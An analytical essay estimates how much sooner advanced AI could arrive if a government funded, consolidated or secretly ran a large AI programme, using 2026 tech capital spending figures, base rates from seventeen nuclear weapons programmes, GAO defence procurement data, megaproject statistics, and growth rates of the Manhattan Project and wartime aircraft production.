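# How fast large technical programmes can scale when money and other resources are made plentiful, and what concealed state investment could do to AI timelines

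## The question and where AI spending stands in 2026

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters argue most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does every kind of mental work at least as well as people do. These forecasts mostly extend trends in how much private companies spend, how many chips they run and how fast their models improve. A government could break those trends by paying for more chips than investors will, waiving building permits and moving its own orders to the front of every supplier's queue. The question is how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if a government did all of this.

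Secrecy could affect both when advanced AI arrives and how well outsiders can forecast it. Hiding a large project takes effort and may slow the work. It also keeps the project out of the figures outsiders use, so their forecasts could be wrong even if the project gained no speed.

### Money, consolidation and priority

Talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually combines several powers of the state. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, defined it as a project that the US government starts, that gathers private AI resources under one organisation, and that spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They estimated that such a project could bring the growth of computing power forward by about two years. Their estimate assumes all three features, and they left the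 degree of secrecy open, so the parts need to be considered separately.

More money raises demand for chips and turbines, but suppliers have to expand production before it can add to the total number of machines. Until they do, a large new buyer may mostly push up prices.

If a state pooled the chips that rival firms already own, the country's largest project would grow at once, but the national total would not change. Berg and Ho thought that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times the computing power, equivalent to about a year of normal growth.

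Legal priority lets a project get scarce goods before other buyers, leaving less for them. The main American tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, by Berg and Ho's count.

Keeping these apart matters more in 2026 than in 2025 because companies have since found much of the money themselves. A forecaster who adds an older estimate for "a national project" to the current private trend risks counting the same dollars twice.

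### Basic terms

Estimates of this kind use a small vocabulary. The examples below are invented unless they name a real case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Growth in a programme's inputs or output over time, stated as a factor per year | Spending that goes from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year is a scale-up of 3x per year |
| Crash programme | A programme that accepts much higher cost in order to finish sooner | A builder pays for three shifts a day to open a plant a year early |
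| Binding constraint | The input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input barely helps | A firm with a warehouse full of chips and no grid connection gains nothing from more chips |
| Lead time | The time between committing money to an input and being able to use it | A turbine ordered in January 2027 that starts generating in January 2030 has a lead time of three years |
| Serial time | The part of a schedule made of steps that must follow one another and that money cannot run in parallel | Engineers wait for a small test run to finish before they fix the design of the large one |
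| Reference class | The set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case | State weapons programmes since 1940 |
| Base rate | How often, or how fast, something happened in the reference class | If 6 of 20 such programmes finished on time, the base rate is 30% |
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation by a computer; the total number measures the size of a training run | One multiplication of two numbers |
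| Training compute | The total FLOP that go into training one model | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, in Berg and Ho's figures |
| H100-equivalent | An amount of computing hardware expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen date | Ten times the FLOP with algorithms three times as efficient makes 30 times the effective compute |
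| Consolidation | Bringing chips, staff and data now spread over several firms under one project | Three laboratories with a million chips each pool them for a single run |
| Concealed programme | A state programme whose existence, purpose or size the state hides from other states and the public | The Manhattan Project before August 1945 |
| Timeline shift | How much earlier or later a given AI capability arrives because of a change in resources | A capability due in 2032 that comes in 2030 has shifted by two years |

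### Who has proposed a state project

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project is from 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought outright nationalisation was unnecessary, and that the companies might have roughly the relationship with the Pentagon that Boeing or Lockheed Martin have. His main reason for expecting a government project was espionage. He argued that a private firm could not keep its trained models from Chinese intelligence, so the state would have to step in. He also doubted that company executives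 should control a technology as militarily important as AGI. He expected the government to act late and clumsily, which seems at odds with the "record-speed" construction he also predicted. The forecast is still open because its dates have not passed.

A few months after his essay, the idea reached Congress. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises lawmakers, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI, which the Commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The Washington Times (2024) described the original Manhattan Project as the secret wartime crash project that built the first nuclear bomb. The Commission set out no specific investment plan, so it is unclear how much of the intended speed would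 come from new money and how much from merging laboratories or taking priority in the queue.

### What Washington has actually started

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, also drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, with better AI as at most a by-product. According to TRT World, the order requires the Department of Energy to combine national laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud systems, AI agents and federal scientific datasets into one research platform. Converge Digest noted at the launch that the order named no budget.

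A year later the programme is under way but small. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits its impact. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in the first year, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million in second-phase awards from the same round.

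On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law permits, as Eastern Eye explained in *Trump’s AI power move*. The Super Intelligence Force got its name from the same usage in October. Early reporting does not indicate that the Force is a weapons programme, although the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a group that coordinates federal work and consults companies, consumers and religious organisations. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock and agreed to commission a report on AI risk, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders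 will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents. The Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express). *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review) examines the Justice Department's linked task force, which coordinates prosecutions and civil cases.

The military buys its AI from companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The public record up to November 2026 contains no federal purchase of chips on a national-project scale, no forced merger of laboratories and no priority order for an AGI programme. The Force's findings are due around mid-February 2027 and could change that. A concealed programme would not appear in the public record.

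### Private spending against the Manhattan and Apollo peaks

Berg and Ho put spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion at 2025 GDP. For Apollo they used NASA's entire budget at the programme's height, which was 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion. Both conversions imply a 2025 GDP of roughly $30.5 trillion. Because the economy has grown so much since, these sums are much larger than the original costs adjusted for inflation.

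Four American companies now spend far more than either peak. They planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to press counts that spring. The investor Charles Fitzgerald, who follows the companies' guidance each quarter, found in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that the top of the range was slightly lower in October than in July.

| Planned capital spending for 2026 | January | July | October |
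|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total, as Fitzgerald gives it | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The midpoint of the October range, $730 billion, is three times the Apollo figure, six times the Manhattan Project figure, and about 2.4% of the GDP figure that Berg and Ho used. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much in a little over three days as agencies and companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission in total.

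Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's total includes its retail and delivery business. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion, or 65%, went to its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (Fitzgerald writes 73%, which his own figures do not support), and some of that serves ordinary storage and databases. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure, about 65% of it servers and networking equipment and the rest data centres, but the same infrastructure runs search and YouTube. Meta uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements, which counts as AI spending but is not obviously a step towards AGI. International Business Times, in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, relayed a New York Times finding that most of the four firms' total goes to AI, but gave no percentage. The comparison with Apollo does not need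 an exact figure, because AI spending would drop under $244 billion only if its share of the total were below about a third.

A better reason for caution is that NASA in the 1960s had one goal, while these four companies compete with each other and use most of their chips to serve customers. Some of their spending also reflects higher prices. For example, Meta attributed one increase in its forecast to more expensive components. On the other hand, capital spending excludes salaries and electricity bills, which the budgets of state programmes included. The comparison shows that the private sector can raise money on a scale beyond Apollo, but not that anyone is running a single programme with one goal on that scale.

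TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Fitzgerald thinks the original four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. If he is right, their increase in that year would exceed Apollo's spending at its peak. A new state budget of Apollo's size would then add about as much as one year's growth in these firms' spending. That is a real addition, but proportionally far smaller than the wartime analogy suggests, which assumes a field with almost no existing spending.

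It is harder to say whether money has stopped being the binding constraint. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, including for equipment and energy. A state with money but no legal priority would find many of the goods already committed to other buyers.

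But investors are getting nervous. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and Alphabet and Meta are seeking $85 billion and $95 billion from the markets, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. A timeline shift is measured against what would have happened anyway, so public money may change the date only a little if it adds to a continuing boom, but the same sum could change it much more if it arrived after private investors had pulled out.

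A forecaster can start by choosing comparable past state programmes and finding out how long they took, then measure how quickly the fastest of them grew and how much time extra money saved. The next step is to test compute, data and talent in turn as the binding constraint. The forecaster can then estimate how much concealment would hinder a programme and how large a hidden one could get, and only then convert the remaining resources into months or years.

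## Choosing a base rate: how long state programmes take

People who call for a state AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which are remembered in large part because they worked. A forecaster can learn from their schedules how quickly a state programme can succeed, but not how often such programmes fail. To estimate the failure rate, the forecaster has to choose cases by how they began, regardless of how they ended.

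Choosing a base rate takes one rule for which cases to include, for example every state that set out to build a certain weapon, and another for what counts as finishing. It is best to fix both rules before looking at the durations, because it is always easy to find a good reason to drop an awkward case. Every case that fits the first rule then has to stay on the list, including the programmes that failed.

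Nuclear weapons programmes are a good place to try this because their goal is fairly clear, governments gave them high priority, and scholars have recorded failures as well as successes.

### Seventeen attempts at the bomb

The most useful list is in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Hymans. He took a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and kept only the states they classed as having "pursued" the bomb, leaving out those that merely explored the idea. He counts a project as starting when the state decides to pursue the bomb. It succeeds when the state carries out its first successful test explosion or, in rare cases, puts working weapons into service without a test. It fails when the state abandons the aim.

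Hymans removed Argentina from the dataset because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He added Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974 but never got one, and Syria, whose project became known only in 2007. He also dated North Korea's success to its second test, in 2009. He thought these changes did not alter the basic trend, but he warned that all such lists are quite unreliable.

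These are the durations in his chart:

| Country | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
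| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided in 2012 | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking 7.6 years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those three took 17.3 years on average.

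The base rate for a given number of years is the share of all 17 projects that succeeded within that time. Three states (the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa) had a bomb within five years, or 18%. Four more (the United Kingdom, France, China and India) had one within ten, bringing the total to seven, or 41%. Ten of the 17 projects eventually succeeded, or 59%.

With only seventeen projects, a standard 95% interval around the ten-year figure runs from about 22% to 64%. Even this is probably too narrow, because it treats the projects as independent, and several of these states copied, helped or feared one another.

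### Why an abandoned project is not an unfinished one

A common mistake is to count only the ten successful projects. Seven of them took ten years or less, which would put the chance of success within ten years at 70% instead of 41%.

A subtler mistake is to use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard statistical tool, and treat the six abandoned projects as if their records had merely stopped. Medical researchers use this estimate when patients leave a trial early. At each success, it calculates the share of cases still running that succeeded at that moment, excluding any that have already left. In year 9, ten projects are still running, so China's success counts as one in ten. Iraq then drops out, eight remain, and India's success in year 10 counts as one in eight. The estimate for year 10 is 44%, only slightly too high.

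The error grows as more projects drop out. By year 29 only North Korea and Libya are left, so North Korea's success halves the estimated chance of failure and raises the estimated chance of success from 67% to 83%. By then, 59% of projects had actually succeeded.

The method goes wrong by assuming that the states that gave up would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as those that carried on, which is hard to believe here. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an article drawn from the book, Hymans writes that only one of the six failed projects, Iraq's, had made much progress by the time it ended. He also thought that leaders tend to lose interest because a programme is going badly. Abandoned projects should therefore count as failures. Iran's is different because it really was unfinished when he drew the chart. If the forecaster treats only Iran's project as unfinished, the estimate for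 year 29 is about 62%.

### What counts as finished, and who is missing

The measured length of a nuclear programme also depends on what counts as finishing it. Many analysts stopped waiting for a test explosion and began to count a state as nuclear once it had enough plutonium or enriched uranium for one bomb. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) describes how this changed estimates of North Korea. In November 1993 American intelligence concluded that the country already had one or two weapons. By that measure, its project took at most 13 years. North Korea's first test came in 2006, but it probably yielded less than one kiloton, and Hymans counted it as a failure. Counting to the 2009 test gives 29 years, though Hymans wrote in *Botching the Bomb* that this test did not work properly either.

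India just meets the ten-year cutoff if its 1974 test counts as the finish. That test yielded perhaps two to four kilotons, and Indian scientists thought they needed another before the weapon could enter service. The next test came in 1998. If India finished then, the number of programmes that took ten years or less falls to six of 17, or 35%.

The list also leaves out states that only looked into building the bomb, such as Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. Leaving them out is right for estimating how a committed programme turns out, but not for estimating whether a government that has begun to discuss a programme will ever finish one.

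A harder problem is that the list may omit projects that outsiders never discovered. A successful project usually ends in an explosion that other states can detect, whereas a failed one can disappear unnoticed. Syria's nearly did, and without it the list would have 16 projects and a success rate of 63%. Any projects missing from the list are probably failures, so the true rate may be somewhat lower than 59%.

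### Why the later projects did so badly

Six of the seven early projects finished within ten years. Of the ten later ones, only South Africa's did. Which figure applies to a new programme depends on why the later projects were slower.

Hymans blamed management. Building a bomb requires many skilled people to work carefully and inventively for years. He argued that they do so when leaders give them resources and control over their own work. States with a professional civil service tend to do this, while rulers who govern through personal loyalty and fear, which he called "neo-patrimonial" rule, tend to interfere. More of the later projects were run under such rulers.

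His best case is Iraq. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium, as Hymans recounted. Libya bought its equipment from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in the packing crates.

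Technical difficulty explains the slowdown poorly, since the technology became more familiar over time. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) looked at how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges and concluded that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. But technical ability has been a poor predictor of how soon a state will get a bomb. Hymans quoted two veterans of the American nuclear programme who thought that any well-industrialised country could get one in less than three years, yet none of the 17 projects was that fast. Most official American and Israeli estimates from the 1990s predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and later ones moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015.

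Weak states and weak industry are more serious rival explanations. Hymans pointed out that China built a bomb while poor and hungry, and that Iraq and Libya failed despite plenty of oil money, but a country can have money and still lack engineers and factories. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, noted that Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987 and that they still achieved little. He thought Iraq lacked trained people and an industrial base. He also asked why Iraq succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons if the style of rule was the problem. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, in War on the Rocks, falls somewhere between the two views. On its account, such dictators weaken formal institutions to stay in power, and then lack the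 means to run a complex technical programme.

Treaties probably played a limited part in the slowdown at first. Hymans accepted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty closed the easiest routes to a bomb, but he thought it became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers widened their export controls and inspectors became more thorough. That was at least 20 years after the slowdown began, and nine of the ten later projects had started by 1985.

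Military attack has a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, and by Hymans's account this led Saddam to turn vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. American bombs mostly missed the Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, Iraq's project ended with that war, and Syria's apparently ended with an Israeli air strike in 2007. These are two of the six failures, which is too many to dismiss military attack as a cause.

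The remaining possible explanation is urgency. Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers McAllister and colleagues brought together, found it hard to explain the American speed without the Second World War, and thought Brazil slowed down because it came to need a bomb less. Hymans replied that his list includes only states that had committed themselves, which already removes most of the difference in will. He also gave France as a counterexample, since it took less than six years even though several prime ministers tried to bury the decision. But he conceded that commitment still varied within the list.

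Fuhrmann also raised an objection that Hymans never quite answered. On Hymans's theory, the Soviet Union was the kind of regime that should have failed, but it built a bomb faster than any country except the United States. The United States itself scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Hymans said that institutions create tendencies which able people can overcome, and gave the example of Nie Rongzhen, a Chinese general who protected his scientists from Mao. That may well be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because a success in a badly run state can then count as evidence for it.

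Seventeen cases are too few to separate all of these causes. Three of the causes (bad management, weak institutions and limited industry) suggest that the United States or China today should be grouped with the early projects. But if the early states were fast because they were frightened, a capable government without a war may be slow. American weapons buying provides a large sample of programmes run under those conditions.

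### The ordinary defence rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covered 104 programmes, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. For the 75 that GAO classes as major, the average time from programme start to a first usable capability was just over 12 years, up from almost 12 in the previous review (Carson, 2026).

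Forty-three of the 75 programmes had already delivered, taking an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Seventeen had not, and expected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. Averaging all 60 gives 11.4 years, so the headline number seems to depend on the unfinished programmes. The other 15 had no reported date or a classified one. The average also excludes six programmes in the portfolio that had yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays.

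The twelve-year average covers only programmes that have delivered or are still expected to. It leaves out cancelled programmes, however long they ran, which is the same problem as with abandoned bomb programmes. GAO listed three programmes that were over or nearly over. The M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, had spent more than seven years in development, and the Constellation frigate more than five. A control system for GPS satellites had taken over 13 years and $7 billion, and a final decision on cancelling it was pending in March 2026.

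The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for work it means to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it (45%) started with immature technology. For most hardware, GAO counts technology as immature until someone has shown a working prototype in realistic conditions. Some programmes were at a much earlier stage. A new fighter variant, the F-15EX, entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years. A Navy hypersonic missile programme finished its time on the route early, but without a capability to deliver. A faster procedure evidently helps when the remaining work is mostly engineering and production. It helps much less when the technology still has to be invented, as much of it would for an AGI programme.

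These figures are not directly comparable with the nuclear ones. Hymans measured the time to a single successful explosion, while GAO measures the time until a unit has equipment it can use and maintain. The defence programmes also had ordinary budgets and no emergency. Their figures are a guide to how long a programme takes when a government declares it a major national priority but runs it through its normal procurement offices.

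### Civil megaprojects

The largest body of evidence on big projects comes from civil ones. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how such projects go wrong, has collected records of more than 16,000, including railways, dams, power stations and Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner reported that 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

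This is a different sort of base rate because it measures how far a project strays from its plan. It can help correct an official date but cannot supply one. It also covers projects such as dams, which are known to be possible, and that may not be true of an AI programme's goal. The data bear on AI mostly through construction, where a state programme would announce opening dates for data centres and power plants and would probably miss some of them. Average cost overruns were 120% for nuclear power stations but 1% for solar farms, which workers assemble from thousands of identical parts. A data centre full of identical racks is more like a solar farm, though the power plant next to it may not be.

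### Which class fits AI

The nuclear projects begun before 1970 are probably the closest match for a crash programme run by the United States or China, because organised states ran them and gave them very high priority. If the programme went through ordinary procurement, GAO's figures would be the better guide. Both choices are uncertain, for reasons that apply to any comparison between AI and past programmes.

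AGI has no agreed endpoint, so two forecasters could accept the same base rate and still give very different dates. Analysts disagreed by 16 years about North Korea's nuclear programme, even though a nuclear test is about as clear an endpoint as a technical programme can have.

An AI programme could also start from an existing industry. Most of the bomb projects began with a laboratory or a small reactor, whereas a state could take over AI companies that already spend more than Apollo did at its peak. This is a good reason to expect a shorter programme than the historical ones, but the nuclear record supports it only weakly. Research reactors did not make the later states fast, and India, the only one with ready access to separated fissile material when it started, still took ten years. However, AI companies would be a much bigger head start than a research reactor, because they are already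 building early versions of what the state would want.

AI progress also comes in usable steps, so a programme that stopped halfway would still leave better models than it began with. A bomb project that stops halfway has no bomb, so it can reasonably be classed as a success or a failure. GAO makes a similar distinction between "linear" programmes, which fix their requirements years ahead, and the repeated cycles of design and testing it found at leading companies. AI laboratories work in cycles, which is a reason against applying the 12-year figure to them, though a state that took them over might impose fixed requirements.

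A forecaster might prefer a class built on technical capability, to avoid guessing at intentions. Blanc (2008), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, traced 52 countries over 57 years and found that most of those with a high potential to make weapons took a decade or two to get there. But her study left out the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had five of the six fastest successes on Hymans's list. Taking the same five out of his 17 shows how much one entry rule can do:

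| Reference class | Projects | Bomb within 5 years | Bomb within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Hymans's projects | 17 | 3 (18%) | 7 (41%) |
| Begun before 1970 | 7 | 2 (29%) | 6 (86%) |
| Begun in 1970 or later | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Without the five recognised nuclear powers | 12 | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) |
| Successes only (a mistake) | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |

The ten-year base rate ranges from 10% to 86%, depending on how the reference class is drawn from the same list of projects. The five-year base rate varies less, and it is below one in three even for the most favourable class that includes failures. A forecaster who expects a state to go from decision to AGI within five years therefore needs a specific reason why AI is different. Industry's head start could be that reason, but the forecaster then has to estimate how many years it saves.

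Someone who cannot choose between the early and late projects can take a weighted average of their success rates. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the early ones gives a 67% chance of success within ten years (0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 10%), and reversing the weights gives 29%. Even a programme that succeeds within ten years may not shorten AI timelines, because a state project that took eight years would bring nothing forward if private companies were going to get there in seven.

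## How fast the fastest programmes grew

Base rates describe what state programmes usually achieve. The famous fast programmes show roughly the most that money, priority and urgency have achieved together, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of success.

### One scale for very different programmes

The comparison uses the time from the decision to commit serious resources to the first working result, along with the growth factor per year:

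growth factor = (later amount ÷ earlier amount)^(1 ÷ years between them)

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, spent $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, or 120 times as much. The midpoints of the two periods are three years apart, so spending grew about fivefold per year (the cube root of 120 is 4.9).

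A growth factor makes a programme that starts from almost nothing look more impressive than it is. A team that goes from one engineer to ten in a year has grown tenfold without straining any supplier. The table therefore also shows how large each programme became.

| Programme | Decision to first result | Growth factor per year | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | September 1942 to July 1945: just under 3 years | About 5x (spending) | 125,000 workers and 0.4% of GDP at peak |
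| Apollo | May 1961 to July 1969: about 8 years | About 1.5x (NASA spending, 1961–66) | Over 400,000 people; 0.4% of GDP, or 0.8% for all of NASA |
| US wartime aircraft | May 1940 to 1944: about 4 years to reach 100,000 planes a year | About 1.9x (planes built, from January 1942) | About 2 million workers; 10% of pre-war GDP |
| Liberty ships | January to December 1941: about 1 year | About 2.4x (building speed, 1941–43) | About 2,700 ships by 1945 |
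| Polaris submarine missile | December 1956 to July 1960: about 3½ years | About 1.5x (submarines in service, 1960–67) | 41 submarines |
| French nuclear power | March 1974 to 1980: about 6 years | About 1.15x (share of electricity, 1974–90) | About three-quarters of French electricity by 1990 |
| Operation Warp Speed (US COVID vaccines) | May to December 2020: 7 months | Undefined, because production began at zero | About $18 billion, or just under 0.1% of GDP |

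The factors measure different things, so the gap between 1.5x and 1.9x means little. The gap between the Manhattan Project and the other programmes is large enough to matter, and it exists in large part because the project started so small.

### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Once the news was out in January 1939, three groups of physicists realised within about a week that one split could set off others in a chain reaction. That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to warn President Roosevelt. The government created a Uranium Committee in October, but it achieved very little over the next three years.

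Ord puts this down to poor management as well as lack of money. In July 1941 British scientists finished the MAUD report, a secret summary of their work on the bomb, and sent a copy to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He described the British results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men pressed for a much larger effort. The Americans needed the British advice because for two years they had considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have blown itself apart before most of the uranium could react.

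The US committed to the Manhattan Project in earnest in September 1942, when the Army put Leslie Groves in charge and the project got a high priority rating for scarce goods (AA-1 according to Ord, AAA according to Berg and Ho). Spending in 1944 made up 51% of the total. Employment peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, but conditions were so bad and turnover so high that about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

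Giving the project priority over other buyers probably worked as well as it did because the project was small compared with the war. Ord estimates that its whole cost equalled nine days of American war spending, so other buyers could give way without much harm. A programme that took several per cent of GDP would have fewer buyers to displace.

The early cost estimates were far too low. The MAUD report priced a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. In December 1942, the science administrator Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt to expect a bill of about $400 million (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The final cost was about $2 billion. The Manhattan Project received more money as the work grew harder, and few members of Congress knew enough to object.

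Much of that money went on pursuing several routes at once. A bomb needed either plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make, or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The project pursued both, and built two huge plants to separate uranium-235, one by pushing gas through barriers and the other with electromagnets. Each plant cost about a quarter of the whole budget. The project later added a smaller plant that used heat. Very late in the war, the engineers realised that the methods worked best at different stages of enrichment and connected them in series.

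The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Nobody could have known in 1942 that choosing plutonium alone would have saved the government a great deal of money. The plutonium route also nearly failed, because reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the reaction too early in a simple gun-type bomb. The scientists had to compress the metal with precisely shaped explosives instead. The United States dropped the two kinds of bomb within three days of each other. Ord partly credits this to accurate scheduling and to a budget that let managers put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind.

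Because they were in a hurry, American teams also gave up on a better method, the centrifuge, when they ran into practical difficulties. After the war, small groups in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

### Which steps took their own time

Ord graded the steps towards an atomic bomb by how long they took and how many countries failed at them. Some were easy for any major power, such as seeing that a chain reaction was possible once fission was known, or designing the gun-type bomb. Separating uranium was extremely hard because of the scale required. It needed no great insight once the methods existed, but it used about 60% of the budget.

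Other steps were cheap but could still delay a country for years. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never found the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Soviet scientists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which do not work with natural uranium, until they learned of their mistake from spies in 1943. More money would not obviously have corrected either error, because the scientists did not know they had made one.

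Ord distinguishes between "insight" and "grind". Money buys grind fairly reliably. About two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's spending went on construction, and only about 8% went on scientific work. But Ord thinks the plutonium bomb would probably have come too late without the insight of three particular experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Production also took time to build up. At the end of the war, after years of building, the plants were making enough uranium for one bomb every two months. The project took three years even with priority for scarce goods and almost no limit on cost.

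### What drove wartime production

Aircraft production is a better guide to what happens when the state orders far more from an existing industry. In May 1940 Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes, which the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought beyond the country's capacity. American factories built about twice that number in 1944 alone. The usual explanation is "learning by doing", meaning that workers and managers improve with each plane they build.

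*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly records from 61 aircraft plants to compare growth in output with growth in inputs. Between January 1942 and the peak, the number of planes produced rose about 3.5 times, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose about 2.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of the growth came from more labour and space, and the rest from using them better. If the rise took about two years, output grew about 1.9x per year. The planes also became much bigger. Measured by weight, Ilzetzki puts the productivity gain at roughly 250%, against about 35% by number, so productivity contributed more to growth in weight than the added inputs did.

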